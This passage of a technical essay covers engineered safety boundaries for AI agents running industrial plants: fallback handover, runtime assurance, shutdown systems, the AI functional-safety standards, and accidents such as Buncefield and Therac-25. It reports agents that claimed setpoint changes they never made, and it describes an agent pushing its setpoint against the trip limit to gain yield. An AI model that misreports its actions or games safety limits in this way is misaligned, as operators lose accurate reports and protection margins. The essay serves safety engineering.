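Half of that is 1.7 minutes, which is shorter than the handover alone. The designers would need a faster fallback, and they should measure how long the equipment takes to respond, since a command such as the sputtering machine's abort can return well before the action finishes.

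### One handover and the way back

With the original heating rate, a handover in this reactor could go as follows:

1. After two and a half minutes, the temperature reaches 130 °C and the monitor trips. The switch stops passing on the agent's setpoints and notifies the agent and the operator.
2. The fallback controller cuts the feed and opens the cooling valve. This takes two minutes, and the temperature reaches 138 °C.
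3. The temperature peaks a few degrees higher and begins to fall. The fallback then holds the reactor at a low feed rate.

The fallback controller has to start from the actual position of each valve. A conventional controller that has run disconnected for a week may have accumulated a meaningless total of past error. If it took over with that total, it could suddenly move the cooling valve to the wrong position. Engineers avoid this by making the idle controller track the valve's actual position.

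Returning control to the agent is harder than taking it away. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to do it. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the trip condition clears. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular plant state or an operator's decision.

Without a latch, control could switch back and forth between the agent and the fallback near 130 °C. The fallback cools the reactor to 129.9 °C, the agent regains control and heats it to 130 °C, and the fallback takes over again within seconds. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and interrupt other components. One remedy is hysteresis, which sets the return temperature well below the trip temperature. If the agent regained control at 122 °C and the reactor heated and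 cooled at 4 °C a minute, each controller would run for two minutes at a time. Hysteresis slows the switching but does not stop it if the agent keeps making the same mistake.

A filter that adjusts commands gradually is another option, although sources disagree on whether it prevents chatter. Hobbs and colleagues write that such filters eliminate it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the problems of safety filters and prefers Simplex for real-time systems with little computing power. A filter that is smooth in a mathematical model may still chatter in equipment that samples its sensors at intervals, so a plant should test for chatter under either design.

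*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that returns control once the system is safe and stable. That condition is too weak for the reactor, because stability under the fallback does not show that the agent has stopped making the mistake that caused the trip. It makes more sense to keep the switch latched until an operator has found the cause.

The agent can then regain control in stages. When Sha and colleagues introduce a new controller, they first give it live measurements and monitor its output without using it. They switch over only after the output settles. An agent could send proposals to the gate for an hour in the same way, with the fallback still in control. The reactor does not respond to the agent's proposals during this trial, and the agent may behave differently once it does, so the monitor has to stay active after the switch.

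### Five possible responses

A full handover is only one possible response to a refusal. For each response, the table gives an example of a process where it is reasonable and one where it is dangerous. A real plant would need its own hazard analysis.

| Response | Reasonable for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the request to the nearest permitted value | The inflow to a water tank | A burner, if the limit reduces the air but not the fuel |
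| Hold the last accepted value | Humidity in a slow-changing test chamber | A filling tank whose outlet has just blocked |
| Hand over to conventional control | A distillation column near its normal operating point | A fouled reactor, if the controller's settings suit only a clean one |
| Hand over to an operator | A reservoir that takes a day to fill | A reactor with ten minutes of margin |
| Shut down | A conveyor carrying boxes | A barn's ventilation in hot weather |

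Clipping changes the plant least, but it can be dangerous when commands are safe only in combination. For example, an agent might ask a burner for 20 percent more fuel and 20 percent more air. If the gate clips the air increase but allows the full fuel increase, unburnt fuel can collect in the furnace. The gate should clip both flows together or refuse both requests.

Holding the last value the gate accepted works for processes that settle by themselves. It fails when the plant has changed since then, or when the value was already poor, like the drifted substitute target in Rosenthal's column.

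Conventional control is usually the strongest choice because it keeps reacting to measurements. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of backup a plant may need. A reversionary controller takes over the whole job but does it less well. The ordinary control loops of a distillation column are an example. A recovery controller only gets the system out of danger, for instance by cutting the feed and opening the cooling valve.

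Shutting down a reactor can make it more dangerous, depending on which equipment stops. Stopping the feed limits the material that can react, but stopping the coolant pump removes the reactor's means of losing heat. Stopping the stirrer can let unreacted material build up and then react all at once when the stirrer restarts. An emergency button that cuts all power does all three, so the designers have to decide which equipment keeps running and in what order the rest stops.

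Sha and colleagues make the safety controller optional and intend it for equipment that is not fail-safe, which can cause damage when it fails. A conveyor can stop without harming the boxes on it, but an aeroplane in flight cannot safely stop, and Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks in which it flies in a safe circle. Similarly, a reactor can stay at low feed with its cooling running, producing little, while people work out what went wrong.

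A takeover by the backup can also be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues describe an interlock monitor for cases where the backup has a solution but should not carry it out, such as when the solution is a sudden move by a robot that is physically attached to another. Similarly, in a plant, abruptly closing a vessel's inlet while a tanker is unloading into it could overpressure the hose, so the tanker's pump has to stop first.

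### What aviation adds

Runtime assurance is probably most developed in aviation. Hobbs and colleagues use the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as their main example. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

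The untrusted controller in this case was a human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. It uses one fixed manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training.

The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study to find out how late the system could act, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers then decided that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds remaining would not count as a nuisance.

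After a needless shutdown, a plant operator with a bypass key may also be tempted to use it. Rosenthal's gate ended 50 runs in which the column was operating well, and few operators would leave such a gate connected. Designers cannot simply make the gate trip later, because a reactor's cooling takes longer to work than a jet's elevators. Better measurements and a more accurate recoverable set reduce false trips without using up the safety margin.

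ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this experience into a framework for runtime assurance, an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains two of the standard's main ideas as they stood while the second edition was being prepared. The monitor, switch and recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function's job would require. Every operating point also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation there.

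The coverage rule is meant to prevent a fallback from taking over in a state where nobody has tested it. In Vyas and colleagues' fouled reactor, a fallback designed to keep the feed constant and tested only on the clean reactor would have taken over and failed. The rule would require engineers to test the fallback on a fouled reactor or keep the agent away from feed rates at which no fallback had been shown to work.

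Testing every combination of temperature, feed and fouling may take too long. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses checks during operation so that the backup doesn't have to be verified beforehand. In one such design, described by Hobbs and colleagues, the backup keeps proposing complete paths to a safe state, and a checker stores the latest one that passes. The system can then follow the stored path if the backup fails to find a new one. For the reactor, the path could be a timed sequence of feed and cooling settings. But the checker predicts the outcome with a model, so if the model leaves out the fouling, the checker would approve a useless sequence.

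### Refusals that the agent does not notice

An agent that misses a refusal may repeat the request or act as if the plant had carried it out. The closest evidence so far is that the sputtering agent kept checking whether it could continue after its uploads failed, and that Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. Neither study was designed to measure how often agents miss a refusal.

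Bensalem and colleagues propose sending a signal back to the first layer when a later check fails, so that it can compute a revised plan. They have not tested whether the revised plans are better. Either way, the boundary cannot depend on the agent understanding the signal.

A counter on the protected side is more dependable. For example, the switch could hand over to conventional control and call the operator after three refusals in a row. With a five-minute cycle, the third refusal comes at least ten minutes after the first, and by then the reactor could have reached 160 °C. The counter can detect a stuck agent, but the temperature monitor still has to protect the reactor.

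The operator's screen should also show who has control, and it should take that information from the switch rather than from the agent.

### Handing over to people who rarely run the plant

Handing control to an operator works only if they have time to understand the problem and know how to run the plant without the agent. In the hypothetical reactor, the operator would have five minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act. An automatic fallback should therefore stabilize the reactor before the operator takes over. The handover should include the current measurements, the last accepted setpoints, the refused proposals and the limit that caused the trip.

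CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators may lose skills, including the ability to run equipment manually. They also warn that false alarms from an AI system can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Their guidance gives no data on how quickly skills fade.

The concern is reasonable because if an agent hands over twice a year in a plant with five shift crews, each crew takes control only once every two and a half years on average. A better agent makes this worse, because it hands over less often and the remaining cases tend to be harder. Running the plant without the agent for one shift a month per crew would maintain ordinary skills, with some loss of efficiency. It would not prepare crews to take over a reactor that is already heating at 4 °C a minute, which they can practise safely only on a simulator.

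## The separate shutdown system behind the boundary

One stuck sensor can give the gate a false reading, keep the fallback from taking over, and make the plant look normal to the operator. Plants with serious hazards therefore keep a safety instrumented system (SIS) separate from all three.

### Sensor, logic and valve

An invented vessel will serve as the example. Gas reacts in it at 8 bar, and it may rupture if the pressure runs well past 10. An agent chooses the pressure setpoint and an ordinary controller holds it. The SIS works separately:

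1. Its own transmitter measures the pressure.
2. Its own logic solver, usually a PLC certified for safety work, compares the reading with a trip limit of 10 bar several times a second.
3. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the logic solver cuts the current that holds open a separate valve on the gas supply.
4. A spring closes the valve, which stays shut until a person resets it.

Because of the spring, a power failure or a broken wire also closes the valve. These faults stop production unnecessarily, but they are safe. The dangerous faults leave everything looking normal. For example, a valve can seize open with no sign of a problem until it has to close.

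The SIS needs its own equipment because faults in the control equipment often cause the emergencies it has to stop. Suppose the controller's transmitter sticks at a low reading once in 20 years, and the controller responds by letting in more gas. If the SIS has its own transmitter and fails on one demand in 200, the vessel ruptures at a rate of 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 a year. If both systems read the same transmitter, the fault that raises the pressure also prevents the trip, so the rate is 0.05 a year, or 200 times higher. A shared valve causes the same problem, since a control valve that has jammed open cannot cut off the gas.

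Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern this equipment. IEC 61508 applies to safety electronics in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants, and its first part covers the specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance of a safety instrumented system (SIS) (IEC, 2016). Engineers first analyse the hazards and decide how much they must reduce each risk. They then assign that reduction to particular safeguards, specify each one, and test the finished system against its specification.

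IEC 61511 also requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that it can't compromise the SIS, unless the owner builds the control system to the same standard. The owner can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for protection that runs in an ordinary control system. That limit would apply to an agent's gate that runs as normal plant software, however well the gate had performed in trials.

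### Failure on demand and the four integrity levels

A demand is an occasion on which the SIS has to act. Between demands the system sits idle, so a dangerous fault can remain hidden until the next test. Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults that the system's self-checks miss, and τ the time between full tests. At time t after a test, the probability that the system has failed is about λt. Averaging this over the interval gives the average probability of failure on demand:

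PFDavg = (1/τ) · ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

With λ = 0.01 a year and one test a year, PFDavg is 0.005, so the system fails on about one demand in 200. Just before each test, the probability of failure is twice that average.

The figure covers the whole chain. For the invented vessel, the valve might contribute 0.0039, the transmitter 0.001 and the logic solver 0.0001. Spending money on a second valve would therefore reduce the total far more than buying a better logic solver, which would hardly change it.

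IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level is based on the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) for functions called on no more than once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions called on more often.

| Level | PFDavg, low demand | Dangerous failures per hour, high demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
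| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The vessel's shutdown function is in the SIL 2 range. These numbers cover only random equipment failures. They exclude what IEC 61508 calls systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing or procedures. The same definition appears in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). If an engineer types a trip limit of 100 bar instead of 10, the system fails on every demand, and no value of λ predicts this. IEC 61508 therefore also regulates how people specify, write and check the software, with stricter rules at higher SILs.

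### How an agent can erode the SIS without touching it

Operators used to run the vessel at 8 bar. A surge of more than 2 bar, enough to reach the trip limit, came about once in ten years. For rare demands, the accident rate is simply

accident rate = demand rate × PFDavg = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

or one rupture in 2,000 years.

Then the owner installs an agent to improve the yield, which rises with pressure. The gate permits setpoints up to 9.8 bar, and after a few weeks the agent settles at 9.7. A surge of 0.3 bar is now enough to reach the limit, and surges of that size happen about once a month. The SIS shuts the valve each time, as designed, even though every setpoint was within range and the agent has no access to the SIS.

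The simple formula would give 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 accidents a year, which is too high. It counts every demand that arrives while the system is broken, but the first of those demands already causes the accident, and the accident exposes the fault. Accidents therefore can't happen more often than hidden dangerous faults do, which is 0.01 a year. If demands arrive at random at a rate D, a better formula is

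accident rate = λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

The square bracket is the probability that at least one demand arrives between the fault and the next test.

| Demands | Simple formula (accidents a year) | Better formula (accidents a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.0005 | 0.00048 |
| One a year | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| One a quarter | 0.02 | 0.0075 |
| One a month | 0.06 | 0.0092 |
| One a week | 0.26 | 0.0098 |

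With monthly demands, the rate is close to its ceiling of 0.01 a year, which is twenty times the original 0.0005.

The integrity level also drops. Monthly demands make this a high-demand function, and its λ of 0.01 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is SIL 1. The same transmitter, logic solver and valve met SIL 2 before the agent was introduced. If the hazard still requires SIL 2, IEC 61511 also requires a high-demand function to keep working after a single hardware fault, which one chain of equipment cannot do.

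Testing every week instead of every year would lower the accident rate only to about 0.0011, still twice the original, and each test interrupts production and gives somebody a chance to leave the equipment in the wrong state. In Huang and colleagues' robot system, the language model extracted a related requirement from the machine-safety standard, that the system must detect dangerous failures no later than the next demand. Detecting a failure at the next demand is too late for a vessel with only one shutdown chain.

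Over eight years the SIS would trip about 96 times, and the probability of an accident in that period is only about 7 percent. The plant would most likely have a long record of successful shutdowns, which a manager could easily mistake for proof that the arrangement is safe.

The best remedy is to set the agent's upper limit by the size of ordinary surges, not by the trip limit. Counting trips on the protected side can show whether that worked. If the design assumes one demand in ten years, the probability of two or more in a given year is about 0.5 percent. A rule that removes the agent's authority after two trips in twelve months would therefore almost never penalize an agent that kept to the design assumption. Counting how often the pressure passes 9.5 bar would give an earlier warning.

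### The position of the standards on AI

The demand rate turns out to matter for how an agent is classified. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into four usage levels:

- Level A: the AI is part of the safety system.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only to develop the safety system.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI is outside and has no effect on the safety function, because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control".

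Its example for Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The agent at 9.7 bar belongs in Level C even if it is not connected to the SIS.

A second scale describes the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs extra methods that engineers can identify, and Class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. A large language model that operates a plant is very likely Class III today. The technical report offers no adequate approach for that class at Levels A, B or C. Existing methods apply to every class at Level D, which is also the only level where the AI may keep learning while it operates.

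If a fixed boundary holds the demand rate at the value the SIS designers assumed, the owner can argue that the agent belongs at Level D. An assessor might not accept this. The report's example of segregation is a sandbox or hypervisor, which isolates one program from another, and neither would have stopped the agent from raising the pressure. The owner would have to base the case on the gate's limits and the record of demands.

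The binding documents are still being updated. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on Part 1 of the third edition, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope, in the British Standards Institution's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I software directly and Class II software in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It includes no such provision for Class III software, though the integrity levels could still apply to the hardware that runs it. The final wording may differ.

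TS 22440 will set requirements for the subject the technical report covers. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the first part covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, among other things. An industrial agent with a separate shutdown system fits that description. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes a second part with guidance. The third part contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. For process plants, the current IEC 61511 series sold by IEC (2026) still has the 2016 edition of Part 1, with a 2017 amendment.

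In the meantime, CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to add the AI system's failure states to their existing functional-safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the system. For the vessel, this would mean repeating the hazard analysis and including an agent that holds the setpoint just below the trip as a new cause of high pressure.

### When two safeguards share a cause

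Engineers often install a second shutdown chain so that either one can stop the gas. Suppose λτ is 0.02 for each chain, so that one alone has a PFDavg of 0.01. If the chains fail independently, the probability that both have failed at time t is (λt)², and the average is

(λτ)²/3 = 0.0004/3 ≈ 0.00013

This is slightly more than 0.01 × 0.01, because both chains are at their least reliable together, just before a test.

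Some faults hit both chains at once. One technician may miscalibrate both transmitters, or the same sludge may block both of their pipes. The usual model calls the shared fraction of failures β and adds a term for it:

β · λτ/2 = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

With a shared fraction (β) of 5 percent, common causes contribute almost four times as much as independent failures. The second chain therefore improves the system about 16-fold, rather than the 75-fold expected if all failures were independent. A third identical chain would cut the independent part to about 0.000002, but the common-cause part would stay at 0.0005. If β were 10 percent, the two-chain system would drop from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

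Using different equipment protects against common-cause failures better than adding another copy. The transmitters can come from different makers or measure in different ways, and two technicians can test them on different days. IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes to Part 2 in the upcoming third edition of IEC 61508.

The two computers in Huang and colleagues' robot system are built around the same chip, and the claim that protection continues after a fault assumes that only one fault occurs. If both ran the same neural network and it failed to recognize a person crouching behind a pallet, neither would stop the robot.

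An agent's gate and the SIS are also two safeguards, and a hazard analysis is likely to multiply their failure probabilities. If the gate misses one dangerous command in 100 and the SIS fails on one demand in 200, the calculated chance that both fail is one in 20,000. If a shared fault disables both one time in 1,000, the true chance is about twenty times higher. The table lists what the two might share.

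| Shared item | How one fault can defeat both | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A transmitter reads 3 bar low, so the gate admits the setpoint and the SIS does not trip | Separate transmitters on separate pipe connections (comparing and voting between them is a further step) |
| Network | A flood of traffic delays the gate and cuts the SIS off from its valve | Direct wiring from the SIS sensor to its logic and valve |
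| Power | A supply failure stops the gate and any shutdown action that needs power, such as starting a cooling pump | Separate supplies, and valves that close without power |
| Software | Both use the same faulty routine to convert units | Different code from different engineers |
| Engineering workstation | One wrong or malicious download changes both, and the attackers behind the Triton malware reached a shutdown system through such a computer | A separate workstation and a physical lock on program changes |

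The SIS can send readings out for display with little risk, as long as no data can travel back to it. The gate should not depend on those readings alone, because that would recreate the shared-sensor problem in the first row.

### Buncefield: an independent switch that could not act

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's regulators for major hazards, describes two devices that monitored the tank's level. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and could trigger three alarms, each at a higher level. An independent switch, set above all three, was supposed to close the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm.

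The gauge stuck at 3:05 am, and the displayed level stopped rising. None of the three alarms could sound, because they all used the stuck reading. The switch did not act either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. It exploded just after six, probably ignited by a spark from the firewater pump as it started. Over 40 people were injured and nobody died. The fire lasted five days. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies were convicted, with fines and costs of almost £10 million.

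The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal use. The lowered position was only for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not explained this. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without it, the lever could stay down after a test or drop by itself.

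This is a systematic failure, and it breaks an assumption in the formula for PFDavg, that a test leaves the equipment in working order. If each test has a probability p of leaving the switch disabled until the next one, then for small p

PFDavg ≈ λτ/2 + p

With the earlier value of 0.005 and a p of 0.1, the result is 0.105, which is too high even for SIL 1. Testing more often would not reduce p. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

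The gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the explosion. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but they did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. The unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site depend more on the other, but nobody in management examined the two together.

Accounts differ on whether the gauge system could have raised the alarm itself. The European Commission Joint Research Centre describes an installed function that compared the intended movement of fuel with the measured level, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for this tank. The COMAH Competent Authority mentions an alarm for such discrepancies only in later versions of the system.

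No AI was involved at Buncefield, so the accident can't show how an agent would have behaved. An agent that relied on the gauge would have seen the same false level as the supervisors. It might have noticed that the level hadn't changed for two and a half hours during a delivery, although the control room had no direct reading of the flow in that pipeline. The supervisors didn't know that the flow had jumped from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

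The accident is relevant to the boundary around an agent. On paper, Tank 912 had three alarms and an independent shutdown, but these relied on only two measurements, and both had failed. The supervisors had also become used to filling until an alarm sounded. Throughput at the site had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, storage was short, and they sometimes let the level pass the highest of the three alarms. Under pressure, they had moved the normal operating point towards the protection, much as the invented agent did at 9.7 bar. An agent rewarded for using every cubic metre of storage would have a similar incentive, though tests would be needed to show how far it would go.

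### Therac-25: when software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the strong beam from reaching a patient directly. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer left much of this protection to the same software that controlled the treatment.

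In some of the accidents, an operator typed the wrong mode and corrected it within a few seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program kept the old setting, and the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place. The Therac-20's software had a related bug, but its hardware blew a fuse and nobody was hurt, so the bug went unnoticed for years.

The Therac-25 program was conventional code with no learned component. It shows that a deterministic check can fail along with the function it supervises when both belong to the same program, and that old hardware can hide serious faults in the software. Software can still be fit for safety functions, and most modern SIS logic solvers run software developed under IEC 61508 or a similar standard. The comparable mistake in the invented plant would be to remove the pressure trip because the agent had run for years without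 an accident, even though the trip was the reason there had been none.

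## The measurements the boundary relies on

The gate, the fallback and the shutdown system all act on readings, so they can act wrongly when a reading is wrong, even if their rules are correct. The plant is in state x, but the gate can only compute G(x̂, a), where x̂ is the state its instruments report.

In the invented 10-square-metre tank, a gauge that reads just 0.3 metres low can cause a spill. At full flow, the gate signals the valve to close at 3.5 metres because another 5 cubic metres enter before it has closed, which fills the tank to its 4.0-metre rim. With the faulty gauge, the gate sends that signal at a true level of 3.8 metres, and 3 cubic metres run over the rim even though the rule, the code and the valve all work.

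Four different problems can cause such a spill:

- The state is missing. The gate never receives the level, so it finds a request for 2 cubic metres a minute in range and admits it even when the tank is nearly full.
- The state is stale. At full flow the level rises 0.2 metres a minute, so a correct reading that is 90 seconds old is 0.3 metres too low.
- The sensor is faulty, for example because dirt has shifted its calibration.
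- Somebody has falsified the data, either at the sensor or on the way to the gate.

A remedy for one measurement problem may not help with others. For example, a timestamp shows that a reading is old, but it doesn't help detect a badly calibrated gauge, whose readings are wrong even when they are current.

### One command, two machine states

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, studied missing state in language models that allow or deny commands to industrial controllers. One command sets a machine's speed to 100 revolutions a minute. It is acceptable while the machine's light curtain, a row of beams that detects a person reaching in, is clear, but forbidden when something interrupts the beams.

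A check that reads only the text must fail on such a pair, and the proof is short. Let f(c) be its answer to command c. The right answer is "allow" in state s₁ and "deny" in state s₂, but f receives the same c both times and gives the same answer, so it is wrong once. Random answers don't help. If f allows the command with probability q, the expected number of correct answers is

q + (1 − q) = 1

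out of two, whatever q is. The chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is never more than one in four. A larger model faces the same limit because the missing fact isn't in its input.

The researchers built 15 pairs of machine states from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of the pairs, the two states differ in a single value. For example, opening the mixing tank's inlet valve is right at a level of 50 percent but wrong at 96 percent. Each model first received the command alone, then the command with the plant's rules, and finally the machine state as well. It answered five times at each stage, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. They counted a pair as correct only if the model was right about both states.

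| Checker | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Fixed program applying the rules | – | – | 15 of 15 |

Without the state, no model reliably told the two cases apart. The three isolated successes came from answers that varied between identical prompts.

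Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this failure. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and got 17 of the 50 test cases right, while Mistral Small denied everything and got 33 right. The larger model scored higher only because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones.

With the state supplied, the models could answer correctly but did not always do so. Llama 3.1 denied 94 percent of the cases, even though the state showed that many were safe. Mistral 7B got four pairs right, about as many as random guessing would, but guessing would also get about four pairs exactly backwards, and Mistral 7B got none backwards.

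The fixed program's perfect score shows that the rules and the state contain enough information to determine the answer for every pair. It is not evidence of safety, because the researchers used the same rules to decide the right answers. If a rule were wrong for the real machine, the program would still score 15.

The test is also small, and its authors wrote the commands and most of the rules. Even if the pairs were a random sample of industrial commands, a score of 13 out of 15 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent. The models are small and came out between 2023 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models would do with the state, although the proof applies to those models too.

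A control experiment in the study also shows the effect of wrong readings. The researchers swapped the two states within each pair, so that the model saw a clear light curtain when the original case had an interrupted one. Judged by the original cases, every model scored zero. Mistral Small, the best of them, reversed both answers in 14 of the 15 pairs. The fixed program would have reversed all 15, because a checker that follows its readings will also follow false ones.

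Filters that screen text for harmful content have the same limitation. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless. Neither filter received the machine state. A gate therefore needs the current state from a validated source, not from a claim in the request that the guard is closed.

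### Readings with an expiry time

In Taukoor and colleagues' tests, the state was always complete and current. In a plant, a reading may pass through a controller, a network and a database before it reaches the gate, and any of them can delay it. An uncleared alarm, like those on the sputtering machine's list, can also be out of date.

The gate can allow for age by assuming the worst since the reading. For the tank at full flow, a reading h of age t minutes is usable while

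h + 0.2t ≤ 3.5

A reading of 2.5 metres therefore stays valid for five minutes, and one of 3.4 metres for 30 seconds. When a reading expires, the fallback has to close the inlet as well as refuse new requests, because the inflow that the gate allowed earlier is still filling the tank.

This causes false trips when the network fails but the tank is fine. If the network drops out for a minute once a month, a tank that usually stands at 3.4 metres will trip about 12 times a year for no physical reason. At 3.2 metres, none of these dropouts would trip it. The owner can avoid the false trips by keeping the level lower, which gives up storage space, or by improving the network.

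The timestamp has to come from the instrument, because a gateway that repeats the last value it received and stamps it with the current time makes a dead sensor's last reading look new. A gate whose clock runs two minutes slow will also accept readings that are two minutes too old. If all the gate's readings pass through one faulty gateway or depend on one wrong clock, the expiry check fails for all of them at once.

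The state can also change between the check and the action. A light curtain may be clear when the gate allows a speed change but interrupted half a second later, when the motor responds. No expiry time in the gate can be short enough to prevent this, so the machine's own interlock has to test the beam continuously. Taukoor and colleagues advise keeping such interlocks independent of the language interface.

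### A drifting sensor in a timber kiln

A program can easily detect a broken sensor wire or a sudden jump in the readings. A constant offset is harder to detect, and drift, an error that grows slowly, is often the hardest because each reading looks much like the one before it.

RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested how AI agents handled sensor drift in a simulated sawmill. According to a report in the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, the agents supervised a timber kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false values. None of the tested models identified the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged.

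The article doesn't name the models, give the number of runs, or say whether a conventional fault detector would have done better, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. It does describe a case where the product spoiled even though the boundary limited the agents' actions, because limits on actions don't check whether a reading is accurate.

RISE is working on adding descriptions to plant data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits, its unit and which values are reasonable. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, argues that an agent can only perform as well as the information from its tools allows. A temperature of 50 °C is normal in a kiln but may be a serious fault in a cooling system. These descriptions would help an agent notice an absurd value, but a drifting sensor's readings can stay within the reasonable range until the wood is ruined. Vinnova's *Operational Technology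 for Reliable Interoperability* says the project that includes this work runs until April 2029, so fuller results may follow.

Detecting sensor drift requires a second source of information. Suppose a kiln holds wood with a dry weight of 10,000 kilograms, and its sensor shows moisture falling from 30 to 18 percent of that weight in 12 hours. That would mean 1,200 kilograms of water had left the wood. If the humidity and flow of the exhaust air show that only 600 kilograms left the kiln, the wood is still at about 24 percent and the sensor reads six points too low.

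### Texas City: a falling level in a filling tower

The same comparison was available before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers were restarting a unit with a distillation tower 52 metres tall. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that liquid flowed into the tower for about three hours while none flowed out. The tower overfilled, and liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180 people.

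The level transmitter measured only about the bottom 3 metres of the tower. Operators had filled the tower to nearly the top of that range, as they often did during a startup, to avoid losing the level and damaging equipment downstream. From then on, the reading slowly fell. Shortly after one o'clock it was 78 percent, or roughly 2.4 metres of liquid, but the investigators calculated that the true level was about 48 metres. One high-level alarm had been active since the night, and a separate one never sounded.

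A reading can fall in a filling tower because of how the instrument works. It weighs a metal cylinder hanging in the liquid. The liquid's buoyancy makes the cylinder seem lighter, and the transmitter converts that into a level. Once liquid covers the whole cylinder, more liquid makes no difference, and the reading depends only on density:

reading = 100% · (actual density / density assumed in calibration)

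With illustrative densities of 620 and 800 kilograms per cubic metre, the instrument shows about 78 percent no matter how high the liquid is. As the tower heats up, the liquid becomes less dense and the reading drops. At Texas City, the transmitter was also calibrated incorrectly for the liquid in the tower.

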